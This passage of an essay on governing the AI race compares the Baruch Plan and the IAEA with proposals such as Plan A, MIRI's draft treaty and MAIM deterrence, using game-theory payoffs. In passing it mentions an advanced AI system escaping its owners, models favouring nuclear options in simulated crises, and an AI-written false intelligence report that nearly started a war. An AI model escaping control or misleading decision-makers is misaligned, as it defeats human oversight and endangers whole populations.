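The American plan would have taken effect in stages, for which Baruch set no dates. The authority would survey the world's uranium, send in inspectors and take over the dangerous plants. The United States would wait until this system and its punishments were working before it stopped making bombs, disposed of those it had, and gave the authority everything it knew about making them.

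On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. All states would first sign a convention against making or using atomic weapons, and would destroy any they had within three months of its taking effect. Each government would pass laws within six months to punish violators on its own territory. Talks on a system of control could follow, and the veto would stay.

Both governments were trying to avoid going first. In the running example, once one state restrains itself, the other gets 3 for matching it and 5 for building. The first state can foresee this, so it expects 0 from going first and 1 from the race. In a trust dilemma, the second state would get 5 for matching and only 3 for building, so the first state could safely go first. The dispute over the order of steps suggests that each government either thought the other would probably cheat or could not risk finding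 out.

The two orders also differed in which concessions a state could later reverse. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have suspended its own bomb project and let foreigners map its mines and factories, which would have helped American bomber crews find them. If the United States had then kept its bombs, the Soviet Union could have restarted the project but could not have made their locations secret again. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed about nine bombs (Lackey's figure for 1946) while the Soviet project could have continued without inspectors. But the Americans would still have known how to make bombs and could have made more. Each government believed it would bear the more serious risk under the other's plan.

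Small steps are the usual way to reduce such risks, but they were hard to design here. Nine bombs were too few to give up in many stages, and the first thorough survey of Soviet territory would have revealed much of what the government wanted to hide.

On 30 December 1946 the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had little effect, because the plan could not work without Soviet consent and the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. Five days earlier, Soviet scientists had started their first reactor, as part of a crash programme that Stalin had ordered in August 1945. Stalin may have wanted a bomb whatever terms he was offered, in which case a better order of steps would not have saved the plan. The commission kept meeting until 1949 but never reached an agreement.

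### Inspection without punishment

States instead created a much weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). President Eisenhower proposed it in 1953, and it began work in 1957. It owns none of the dangerous plants. Its inspectors check each state's accounts of its nuclear material, put seals and cameras on it, and visit the sites. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, members without nuclear weapons must open all their nuclear material to inspection, while the five recognised nuclear powers open only what they choose.

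If inspectors find a breach, the agency's board can order the state to correct it, stop the agency's own aid and report the case to the Security Council. Any further punishment is up to governments, and a permanent member can veto a Council decision to protect itself or an ally. In April 1993 the board found that North Korea had broken its inspection agreement. The next month the Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. A deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production in 1994 but collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. The agency had detected the breach 13 years before the test, so the weakness lay in how governments responded.

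This arrangement gives states a shared and fairly trusted account of what their rivals are doing, but leaves the response to them. It therefore fits better with the case for reciprocity, and cannot be the enforcer that supporters of world government want.

### Benefits in return for restraint

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that forgo nuclear weapons can also get help with civilian nuclear technology, much of it through the IAEA. Stafford and Trager use this bargain as the model for a similar one on AI. They note that President Kennedy warned in 1963 of a vast increase in the number of nuclear powers within a decade, yet only nine of the roughly 40 countries able to build the bomb have done so. They think civilian aid helped persuade countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to go without the bomb, though they accept that alliances with nuclear powers also mattered.

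Sharing benefits can help keep a laggard in an agreement, as the grim trigger threshold from the previous section shows. Suppose the laggard gets only 1.5 a year from joint restraint, because the agreement leaves its rival ahead. With T=5 and P=1, it needs a discount factor of at least 3.5/4, or 0.875, to keep the agreement. Suppose the leader also shares technology worth 1.5 a year and stops if the laggard cheats. Restraint is then worth 3 a year. Cheating brings 6.5 in the first year, because that year's technology has already arrived, and 1 a year after that. The threshold falls to 3.5/5.5, or about 0.64. A single advance payment of any size would leave it at 0.875, because the laggard would keep the money even if it cheated.

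The leader must also have a reason to keep its side of the bargain. Shared knowledge gives it one, but continuing payments may not. In Stafford and Trager's model, sharing also prevents the two sides from duplicating discoveries and lets the laggard avoid mistakes the leader has already made. The bargain can hold even if the leader cannot perfectly monitor the laggard, or the laggard the leader. One reason may be that a leader gains less from a discovery it hides, because selling products based on the discovery would reveal it.

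The model works best if states can share beneficial technology without giving away dangerous technology. Some critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty think civilian aid has helped spread nuclear weapons technology. The problem could be worse with AI, because a better method of training medical models may also help train dangerous ones.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published its proposal in July 2026. The group offers the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) as a recommendation, not a prediction. In this scenario, which it calls Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, and resume in 2040. (Whether a verified pause could last five years is a question for a later section; in an illustrative example by Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, cooperation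 stops being sustainable after about 19 months.)

Scott Alexander, a writer who contributed to the scenario, explains the controls in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments jointly control the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones. The project expects them to find 98.5 percent of those existing chips. The chips go to data centres that auditors from the other country can enter. Companies may train stronger systems only up to a ceiling, which both governments raise together. Plan A therefore limits what AI can do but sets no fixed limit on the amount of computing. Companies must also publish their training methods, but not the finished models.

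Under the plan described by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each government regulates its own companies and there is no global regulator. The threat of "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction" keeps the agreement in place. America builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its in Canada, where the rival can easily reach them. In the scenario in *A Short Summary of AI 2040*, if the deal fails, America and Canada move to seize the Chinese centres, China destroys its own chips to prevent their capture, and the same happens in reverse in Mongolia. The two sides might also hold remote kill switches for each other's centres. The aim is to return both to roughly the computing power they had before the deal.

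The threat is credible only if carrying it out is better than doing nothing. Suppose the destruction lowers each side's payoff by C. When B catches A cheating, it gets S if it does nothing and P − C if it orders the destruction. In the running example, B will act only if C is less than 1. If falling behind is worth −1,000 instead of 0, B will act as long as C is less than 1,001. The threat therefore works best when both governments think losing the race would be a catastrophe. It would be weaker if they saw AI mainly as a source of wealth. It would also weaken over time, because C would rise every year as their economies came to depend on the data centres.

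*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, adds that the state whose economy depended less on AI might trigger the destruction to gain an advantage. Its main complaint is that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point. In an episode set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree. In the scenario, a practice is expected to be banned if most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", think it unsafe. One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better procedure, and considered even this loose arrangement a significant improvement on the present.

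### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, would stop the race much earlier. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set limits on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, they ban training.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs approval, and inspectors monitor the work.
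- Below 10²², a developer needs no permission.

The ban would have stopped some existing models. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times as much computation as the ban allows, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times as much. The draft also forbids anyone to keep computing power equal to more than 16 H100s, a leading Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 40 percent of their rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, they would take about five years to reach the ban's limit of 10²⁴ operations, but less than three weeks to reach 10²², the point at which training needs approval. The chip limit would therefore be much better at preventing banned training than unapproved training.

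An Executive Council governs the agreement, and its first members are the United States and China. A technical body coordinates inspections, and the two countries can also use their own intelligence services to check compliance. Scher and colleagues want the agreement to cover every country, because if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, someone else might catch up in a couple of years.

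Enforcement begins with export controls, diplomacy and economic sanctions. If these fail, members may use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the development of superintelligence. In a talk on the same research, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher lists destroying infrastructure among the possible measures. The draft proposes building up to all this in stages, starting with transparency and other confidence-building steps. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

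### Proposals for a ban in 2026

Others want governments to start with bans at home. Miotti, who runs the nonprofit ControlAI, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (September 2026) that merely slowing down would not remove the danger. By contrast, the group behind Plan A thinks people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. ControlAI has promoted bills in Britain and the United States. The British bill, which Alex Sobel introduced in Parliament on 8 September, would ban superintelligence in Britain and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. In America, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced legislation with similar aims.

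Internationally, Miotti wants bilateral agreements backed by deterrence, and he would use the West's hold on the chip supply to check that others comply. He envisions a coalition of strong countries that ban superintelligence at home and make sure nobody else builds it, which he says "does not mean a global regulator".

In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) asks every country to enforce a halt on the most dangerous capabilities, particularly AI that improves itself. He also wants AI systems to be licensed, executives to be criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm, and unsafe companies to be excluded from national markets. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk. He made these demands after a week at the United Nations in which 22 countries declared that AI must stay under human control, while President Trump rejected any international scheme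 to govern it.

Miotti describes superintelligence as autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that nobody could control. A rule based on this description would restrict less ordinary computing than MIRI's limits, but it would be harder to enforce in time, because a developer may not know whether a system can outcompete humanity until it exists. An inspector can estimate the size of a training run before it starts.

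### Authorities and treaties compared

| Design | Scope | Inspector | Who punishes | Possible veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Uranium, thorium and all dangerous nuclear work | The authority, which also runs the plants | States acting through the United Nations | None for the listed offences |
| IAEA | Nuclear material, mainly in states without nuclear weapons | The agency | The Security Council and individual states | Any of the five permanent members |
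| Plan A | AI chips, frontier training and published research | Auditors from the rival power | The rival, by forcing the destruction of chips | No voting rule; either power can refuse a new limit |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²² operations, more than 16 H100s, and research towards superintelligence | Inspectors under a technical body, plus national intelligence services | Coalition members, by sanctions and then disruption | The United States and China, while they are the only council members |
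| Ban proposed by Miotti | Superintelligence | Governments, using their hold on chips | Each state at home, and a coalition abroad | Any state can refuse to sign |
| Rules proposed by Aguirre | AI licences and a halt to self-improving AI | Each country | Each country, through its courts and markets | Each country, over its own rules |

Only the Baruch Plan would have created an authority above the great powers, and even it would have depended on states to supply force. The IAEA has some authority of its own to inspect but none to punish. The AI proposals are all for treaties or national laws that states themselves would enforce.

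Under MIRI's draft or Miotti's ban, a small country that refused to join could face sanctions, and perhaps an attack on its data centres, from a coalition it could not resist. That threat may be enough to stop a race among smaller powers. The United States and China would have no enforcer except each other, so their compliance would still depend on the threat of retaliation.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman makes a related criticism of Plan A. He points out that monitoring can reveal a violation but gives neither state a reason to stay in the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change. He also disputes supporters' claim that the system would be "trustless", because each side would have to trust the inspectors, the monitoring equipment and the other side's first declaration of its chips.

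The dispute over which side must be exposed first has also returned. In 1946 the side that was behind would have had to reveal its secrets, whereas under Plan A the leader has more to reveal because its research is more advanced. If the deal failed, the two sides could destroy the new chips, but they could not make a published training method secret again.

### A world government under another name?

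An authority that could force the United States to close a data centre would have to be stronger than the United States. It could probably also win a dispute over trade or borders. Its charter would limit what it was allowed to do, but a body with that much power might ignore its charter, so it would pose the same dangers of tyranny as a world government.

Defenders can reply that an authority doesn't need such power to be useful. Lilienthal's consultants wanted one that would make cheating visible and leave each state able to respond. This answers the objection, but a weak authority would fail if a breach could bring a decisive advantage before other states responded. Russell and Einstein wanted a strong authority for exactly those cases.

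An authority that ran the world's only superintelligence project could gain a decisive advantage, even without soldiers, whereas one that only enforced a ban would not. But the bans are meant to end eventually, and Scher and colleagues suggest a globally monitored AI project as one possible condition for lifting theirs. Whoever controlled that project might then gain the same advantage.

Plan A, too, may lead to something closer to a world authority. According to Astral Codex Ten, once people are confident that AI systems share human aims, perhaps around 2040, governments would give those systems final control over nuclear weapons while people continued to make policy. This would change little in relations between states if each country's systems obeyed only that country, but systems that could overrule every government would be a full enforcer.

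### Controlling computers and controlling uranium

Uranium has few uses outside power stations, weapons and ship reactors, and most people never handle it. By contrast, AI chips can serve hospitals, shops, newspapers and political campaigns, so an authority that inspects their use can learn about almost everything people do with AI. *Is it Actually a Deal?* raises this objection to Plan A's proposal to monitor AI systems while they serve customers. Of the computing power used for this, only the equivalent of 100,000 H100s would have a full guarantee that no records are kept. Another 100 million could have a partial guarantee, and up to 100 billion would have none. The essay adds that governments would probably not respect even the full guarantee, since the plan has no penalty for breaking it.

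In the same exchange, the scenario's author replied that Plan A would still work reasonably well with much more private use. He also argued that surveillance would be worse without the plan, because fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would know less about how they trained it. Scher and colleagues defend their own draft in a similar way. They accept that governments could abuse its powers to track chips and researchers, but think an unregulated race could leave superintelligence in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. Both replies are weaker if superintelligence is likely to be far off, because people would then live under surveillance for many years to guard against a distant danger.

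The controls would also have to cover more computers over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of AI ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs four times the computing their limit allows today would fall under the limit in about 15 months. To keep the same protection, the limit of 16 unmonitored chips would have to fall to one chip within about two and a half years, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers.

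To prevent this, their draft restricts research as well as chips. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research, and they would monitor these people through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan also reserved research on atomic explosives for the authority, but physicists could recognise that work fairly easily. Much AI research can improve both harmless and dangerous products, so the authority would often have to judge what a piece of research was for. Lilienthal's consultants had wanted to spare their inspectors that task.

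## The case for deterrence or a technological lead

MIRI's draft and Plan A both require the United States and China to sign an agreement. Some strategists think a state can protect itself without one, either by threatening to sabotage a rival's project or by staying ahead of it. Doing both would be hard, because the threat works only while each side can find and sabotage the other's projects, and the leading state has good reason to hide and protect its own.

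### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call their version of this threat Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They expect that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, so they doubt that any great power would do nothing while a rival came close to building it. The threatened state would spy on the rival's project, then disrupt it with cyberattacks, and as a last resort strike its data centres. If every state expects this response, a bid for dominance becomes much less attractive.

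The threat is meant to lower T, because a state that builds alone can no longer count on finishing. Suppose its rival has a chance s of stopping the project in time, and that a stopped project leaves the builder worse off by L than if it had held back. Building is then worth (1 − s)T + s(R − L), and restraint is better when

sL > (1 − s)(T − R)

In the running example, if sabotage works nine times in ten, L need only be slightly above 0.2. If T is instead 20 because the winner gains a decisive advantage, L must be nearly 1.9 at the same success rate. If T is 20 and sabotage works only half the time, L must exceed 17.

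If L is zero, building is never worse than restraint, however good the saboteurs are. Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND raised this objection, arguing that a state loses its programme whether it halts or is attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would leave less for research. The state would also reveal its intentions, and rivals could then justify stronger measures. Both effects raise L. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the threat can be useful even if it doesn't stop a race, because it can steer a state away from the most dangerous methods.

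Each side must be able to spot a dangerous project in time and distinguish it from ordinary business. Hendrycks and his co-authors would watch chips, computing power, data centres and the work of leading scientists. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and design their own successors. Hendrycks and Khoja think rivals could find and disrupt such a project, because the data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

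Rivals also have to maintain the threat. Hendrycks and colleagues want them to discuss which projects would provoke which response, build data centres away from cities, and avoid hardening the centres against attack. Inspections could later replace some of the spying. Hendrycks and Khoja see this as a route to a treaty, since wary states are unlikely to accept a halt unless they can detect and stop violations.

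### How it compares with nuclear deterrence

The name deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list what made that condition stable and find that much of it is missing or doubtful for AI:

| | Nuclear deterrence | Deterrence by sabotage |
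|---|---|---|
| **What triggers a response** | A nuclear attack | Gradual progress, with no obvious line |
| **Warning** | The victim can see missiles coming | Rivals may miss a project or misjudge its abilities |
| **Identifying the attacker** | Usually easy | Often hard after a cyberattack |
| **Effect of the response** | Almost certain devastation | Uncertain, since the owner can rebuild or move |
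| **Loss of control** | Warheads do not launch themselves | An advanced AI system might escape its owners |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that much of this comparison is misplaced, because nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM would stop a project before it succeeds, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme. A saboteur therefore doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike, and its attack can stop a project even if nobody knows who was responsible. This only partly solves the problem of identification, because a government that can't tell who attacked it may retaliate against the wrong country.

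### Red lines, hidden progress and escalation

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis argues that the proposal does not yet meet the conditions for stable deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line. Wildeford and Delaney describe how a state could exploit the lack of a clear line by advancing in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as the red line. Abecassis thinks a recursion could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months or years under most projections, and that inspections would let states enforce an earlier line.

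They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested them by taking down the power grid. But a state can prosper without attacking a power grid. Each step towards a vague limit on AI, however, may bring profits and military advantages, so governments would have much more reason to find out where that limit was.

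In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that counting chips and data centres can show how close a rival is to superintelligence. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the model R1, which it had built with far fewer resources than its American competitors used, and senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Better spying would also be risky, because a spy who can measure a rival's progress can probably steal its methods too.

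A state could miss a rival's real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is close to building superintelligence, and that intelligence services raise the alarm in 90 percent of real cases and 10 percent of harmless ones. Only about one alarm in three would be real. Arnold fears that each side, expecting the other to act on such alarms, would try to strike first.

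Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself. Without MAIM, they argue, states would be just as frightened and poorly informed, and would have no agreed steps between doing nothing and going to war. This is a good reply to someone who wants to race without such rules, but a weaker one to someone who proposes a treaty with inspections, which might provide the same information without the threats.

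A state might also be too afraid to carry out its threat of sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 American Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might therefore prefer some risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. If American leaders expect that, the threat won't deter them.

### The argument for staying ahead

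People who want to keep a technological lead believe that a rival will not stop developing the technology. If they are right, a state that holds back leaves its rival as the only one with the technology and gets the sucker's payoff, S. To many Americans, this would mean living under the power of an authoritarian government with superintelligence.

Staying ahead has strong official support in the United States. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made global dominance in AI a national goal, and in September 2026 President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern the technology. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has written that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because AI systems can help make better ones.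 Wildeford and Delaney argue that accepting MAIM would also mean giving up a chance to make the world order more liberal and democratic. They describe an alternative strategy of hiding and hardening US projects and threatening massive retaliation for any attack. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than mutual sabotage without agreed limits.

Supporters also argue that a lead gives a country time to work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country well ahead could use part of its lead to make its systems safe. With a lead of only a week, it could not pause without being overtaken. If a Chinese company could catch up within about six months of an American pause, as Scher and colleagues estimate, the United States could pause for only about that long before losing its lead. It would also have to recognise when to pause, and resist using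 the time to extend its lead.

Specialists disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, and that a quicker, more open race might shorten it. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is already making companies cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument gives little support to a leader that hides its progress, since her case depends on openness as well as speed.

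The value of a lead depends heavily on nuclear weapons. James Fearon argues in the same collection that AGI will not let any state safely attack a well-prepared nuclear power. The attacker would have to find and destroy every submarine, mobile launcher and bomber in an operation it could never rehearse, while the defender used decoys and moved its forces unpredictably. A state with a huge economic and military lead could not conquer even North Korea.

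A LawAI commentary identifies a problem for those who want to win the race to AGI. If AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner will not rule the world, so T is smaller than supporters of racing believe, S is easier to survive, and the case for cooperation through repeated dealings is stronger. If AGI threatens nuclear deterrence, T is as large as they say, but other countries will take great risks to preserve their ability to strike back, so trying to win could start a war.

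### The follower's reasons to attack first

A preventive attack is one that a state makes now because it expects to be in a worse position later. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines the danger that rivals of the United States might attack preventively to stop it from gaining a decisive advantage. The rivals fear that the United States would use this advantage to threaten their survival, which Patell and Guest call "trampling".

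Suppose the follower would lose 1,000 if it were trampled and 300 if it went to war now. If war would certainly stop the leader, the follower should fight when it puts the chance of trampling above 30 percent. Trampling requires three things: a decisive advantage is possible, the leader is about to gain one, and the leader would abuse it. If the follower gives each a 50 percent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of trampling is 12.5 percent and the follower should wait. If the leader's success then removes all doubt about the first two, the chance rises to 50 percent and the follower should attack. The leader can therefore become less safe as it gets closer to winning, even if nobody's view of its intentions has changed.

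The main weakness of the argument for a lead is its assumption that rivals will accept permanent inferiority without trying to prevent it. Hendrycks and colleagues raise this objection to a national crash programme. A rival that is behind also has to judge whether private companies' abilities add to the leading state's power. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered the game of Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

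A country that is behind may still decide not to attack. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might let American companies make the discoveries, then copy them and try to put them to better use. He stresses that leaders will act on what they believe about AGI, so even a mistaken fear of a disarming first strike could cause a war. Patell and Guest note that experts disagree widely about how likely preventive conflict is.

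Protecting AI projects would make an attack less tempting. In the example, if an attack would stop the leader only three times in five, the follower should fight only when the chance of trampling is above 50 percent. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, base their alternative to an all-out race on this kind of resilience, drawing on developments that stabilised the Cold War. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. But Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals could see hardening as a drastic escalation, and that a state with no hope of disrupting a project might turn to full-scale preventive war. Hardening is therefore safer when rivals don't believe the project will bring dominance.

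### Can a leader promise restraint?

The leader could instead try to convince its rivals that it would never trample them. Patell and Guest give two reasons its rivals might doubt this promise. A penalty that matters to a state today may matter little once it has overwhelming power, and its leaders may change or become more ambitious.

In the model, the leader knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but the follower does not. Spending money to show good intentions fails, because an aggressive leader gains even more from avoiding an early war and will spend the same amount. A promise works if the leader would lose at least as much by breaking it as it could gain from dominance. With T=20 and R=3, that loss must be at least 17. The leader would in effect have to impose on itself the penalty that supporters of world government want an enforcer to impose. Damage to its reputation would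 probably be much too small. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries could do little to a state that no longer needed them.

Patell and Guest consider three more demanding devices:

- **Escrow:** the United States would keep many of its AI chips in another country, which could seize or destroy them if it broke its word. Plan A's exchange of data centres relies on a similar hostage. But a sum that is large today might be trivial to a country made rich by AI, and a dominant state might take the chips back by force.
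- **Active shields:** the United States would build weapons that could fire only after an enemy attacked. Rivals would have to be sure that it had no others and could not fool the sensors.
- **Automatic degradation:** an American first strike would trigger the loss of important American assets, such as power to military data centres. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a loosely similar rule, under which UN sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

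Patell and Guest accept that these ideas are speculative and that the United States would be very unlikely to adopt them today. Milder steps include requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how AI models behave. Such steps may be enough to reassure a rival that is unsure whether the United States will gain a decisive advantage and abuse it, though they won't reassure one that is certain it will. In the earlier example, if the follower's estimate that the leader would abuse its power falls from 50 to 20 percent, the total chance of trampling falls from 12.5 to 5 percent. Even if the leader's success then removed the other doubts, the chance would rise only to 20 percent, below the 30 percent at which the follower should attack. The leader's promise may need to last only until the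 follower catches up.

### An enforcer nobody chose

A state that won a decisive advantage and kept it could forbid every other state to build dangerous weapons and punish any that tried. It would be the enforcer that supporters of world government want, but the people under it would have had no say in creating it. A state could reach this position without planning to, if it raced only for its own safety and then found that no one could resist it.

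The result would stop arms races between states but carry the dangers of tyranny that critics see in any world government. If the winner were a democracy, that would offer limited protection, because later leaders would inherit the same power and people in other countries could not vote them out. Deterrence by sabotage is meant to prevent anyone from gaining that position. Hendrycks and Khoja propose relying on it only for some years, until states can move to a system based on inspection.

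## Whether the military AI race is a prisoner's dilemma

Treaties, threats of sabotage and a world government all have to overcome a state's desire to build military AI. This is much easier if the state would build it only because it expects its rival to than if it would build it whatever its rival does, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

The race to field military AI is different from the race to AGI, though politicians often talk about them as one. Armed forces are already putting AI into drones, targeting and command, and they can keep improving it indefinitely, whereas a race to AGI would have a finish line. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) say the finish line is a decisive advantage, and point out that nobody can win a race for GDP in this sense. They don't think states are racing to AGI yet, though they note that some people seem to believe a race has begun.

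### Fielding military AI

War on the Rocks (2026) lists what armed forces hope to gain from AI: better intelligence, advice for commanders, suggested targets, vehicles that steer themselves and find targets, and less paperwork. It also points to recent use in wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. These uses have such different payoffs that no single game fits them all:

| Use | Likely order of payoffs | Game |
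|---|---|---|
| Paperwork, supplies and routine analysis | T > P > R > S | Deadlock |
| Autonomous weapons and targeting | T > R > P > S | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Handing over the decision to launch nuclear weapons | R > T and S > P | None; restraint is best whatever the rival does |

An army that uses AI to manage its supplies better gains even if its rival does the same, so neither side has much reason to want a ban. If both sides race to build autonomous weapons, neither gets ahead and both face a greater risk of accidents. Both would probably prefer to keep people in charge of weapons, though a state short of soldiers, or confident that its software is better, might not.

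A state that can already retaliate after a nuclear attack gains little by letting a machine decide when to launch, and the machine might start a war by mistake. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that people should control this decision. They probably gave up little by agreeing, so the agreement is weak evidence that they would restrain themselves where they had more to gain.

Governments may find it harder to keep AI out of the advice that leaders receive before making that decision. War on the Rocks cites research in which some language models, including one from DeepSeek, were more likely to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises. It also reports that a false intelligence report written by AI nearly started a war between the United States and China in the spring of 2026. Even a state that checks its own intelligence carefully can be drawn into a war by its rival's software,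 so restraint by one side only partly protects against accidents.

These rankings are inferences, because governments rarely say how they would rank all four outcomes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes President Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Both statements suggest that the governments value T highly and fear S. Neither shows whether the government would prefer joint restraint to a mutual race, which the British railway memorandum of 1903 also left out. A Chinese position paper of 2021 is more useful because it warns that military AI could cause miscalculation and escalation, which would lower the value of P.

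*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) observes that every major power says it supports "responsible AI", but the idea of a race leads them to delay or weaken actual limits. States in a prisoner's dilemma would behave this way, since each would like the others to be bound, but so would states in Deadlock that wanted to sound responsible.

### RAND's model of the race to AGI

The model by Abraham and colleagues at RAND is the most explicit attempt to work out the payoffs for AGI. Two countries each choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and developing it faster with less effort to reduce risks. Exactly one of them develops AGI and receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B from adopting the technology later.

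If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country is first with probability x, which is below one half. Any acceleration, by either country or both, costs each of them c. This stands for the added danger of an AI that escapes control, of misuse, or of conflict between great powers. With acceleration as defection, the four payoffs are:

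- T = (1 − x)A + xB − c
- R = (A + B)/2
- P = (A + B)/2 − c
- S = xA + (1 − x)B − c

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50 to 75 percent. Being first is worth 8 more than being second, so the extra 25 points are worth 2. Acceleration against a cautious rival therefore pays if c is less than 2. In general, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when c is positive but less than

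(0.5 − x)(A − B)

Above that boundary, Abraham and colleagues call it a coordination game. The payoffs then have the order of a trust dilemma:

| | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **c = 1** | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| **c = 3** | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | Trust dilemma |

In this model, the countries gain from an agreement to slow down together only because it avoids c. If c were zero, R would equal P.

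The boundary also depends on how much accelerating raises a country's chance of being first. If a cautious country still had a 45 percent chance, accelerating would add only 5 percentage points, and the boundary would fall from 2 to 0.4.

Two countries in a trust dilemma could still easily race, even though both would rather not, if c is only slightly above the boundary. A country should restrain itself only if it thinks the probability that its rival will do so is above (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c. It must be at least 95 percent confident when c is 2.1, just above the boundary, but only 67 percent when c is 3 and 10 percent when c is 20.

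Raising c never makes caution the best reply to a rival that accelerates. Both countries bear c even if only the rival accelerates, and a cautious country also gives up half its chance of being first, so P − S stays at 2 in the example.

### When AGI ends the game

Countries can change pace from year to year, so Abraham and colleagues also study a repeated version. Each year there is some probability that AGI arrives, and its arrival ends the game. Until then, both countries collect returns from ordinary AI progress.

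In the simpler variant, each country picks a pace and keeps it. If c is 1 and AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, joint caution holds only if it earns each country at least 0.11 more a year than being the only one to accelerate would. If the yearly chance is 50 percent, caution must earn at least 1 more a year. This looks hard, since faster development would probably also bring in more money.

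Retaliation improves the prospects considerably. Suppose both countries use grim trigger, and the interim returns are the same at either pace. If h is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year, joint caution holds when

c > h(0.5 − x)(A − B)

With h at 10 percent, c needs to exceed only 0.2 for cooperation, instead of 2. A country that cheats improves its odds for just one year, and AGI probably won't arrive in that year. After that its rival accelerates too, so the cheater gains very little and suffers c. When c is 1, which produced a prisoner's dilemma in the single game, the countries can now cooperate as long as the chance of AGI arriving in the year of the breach is below 50 percent.

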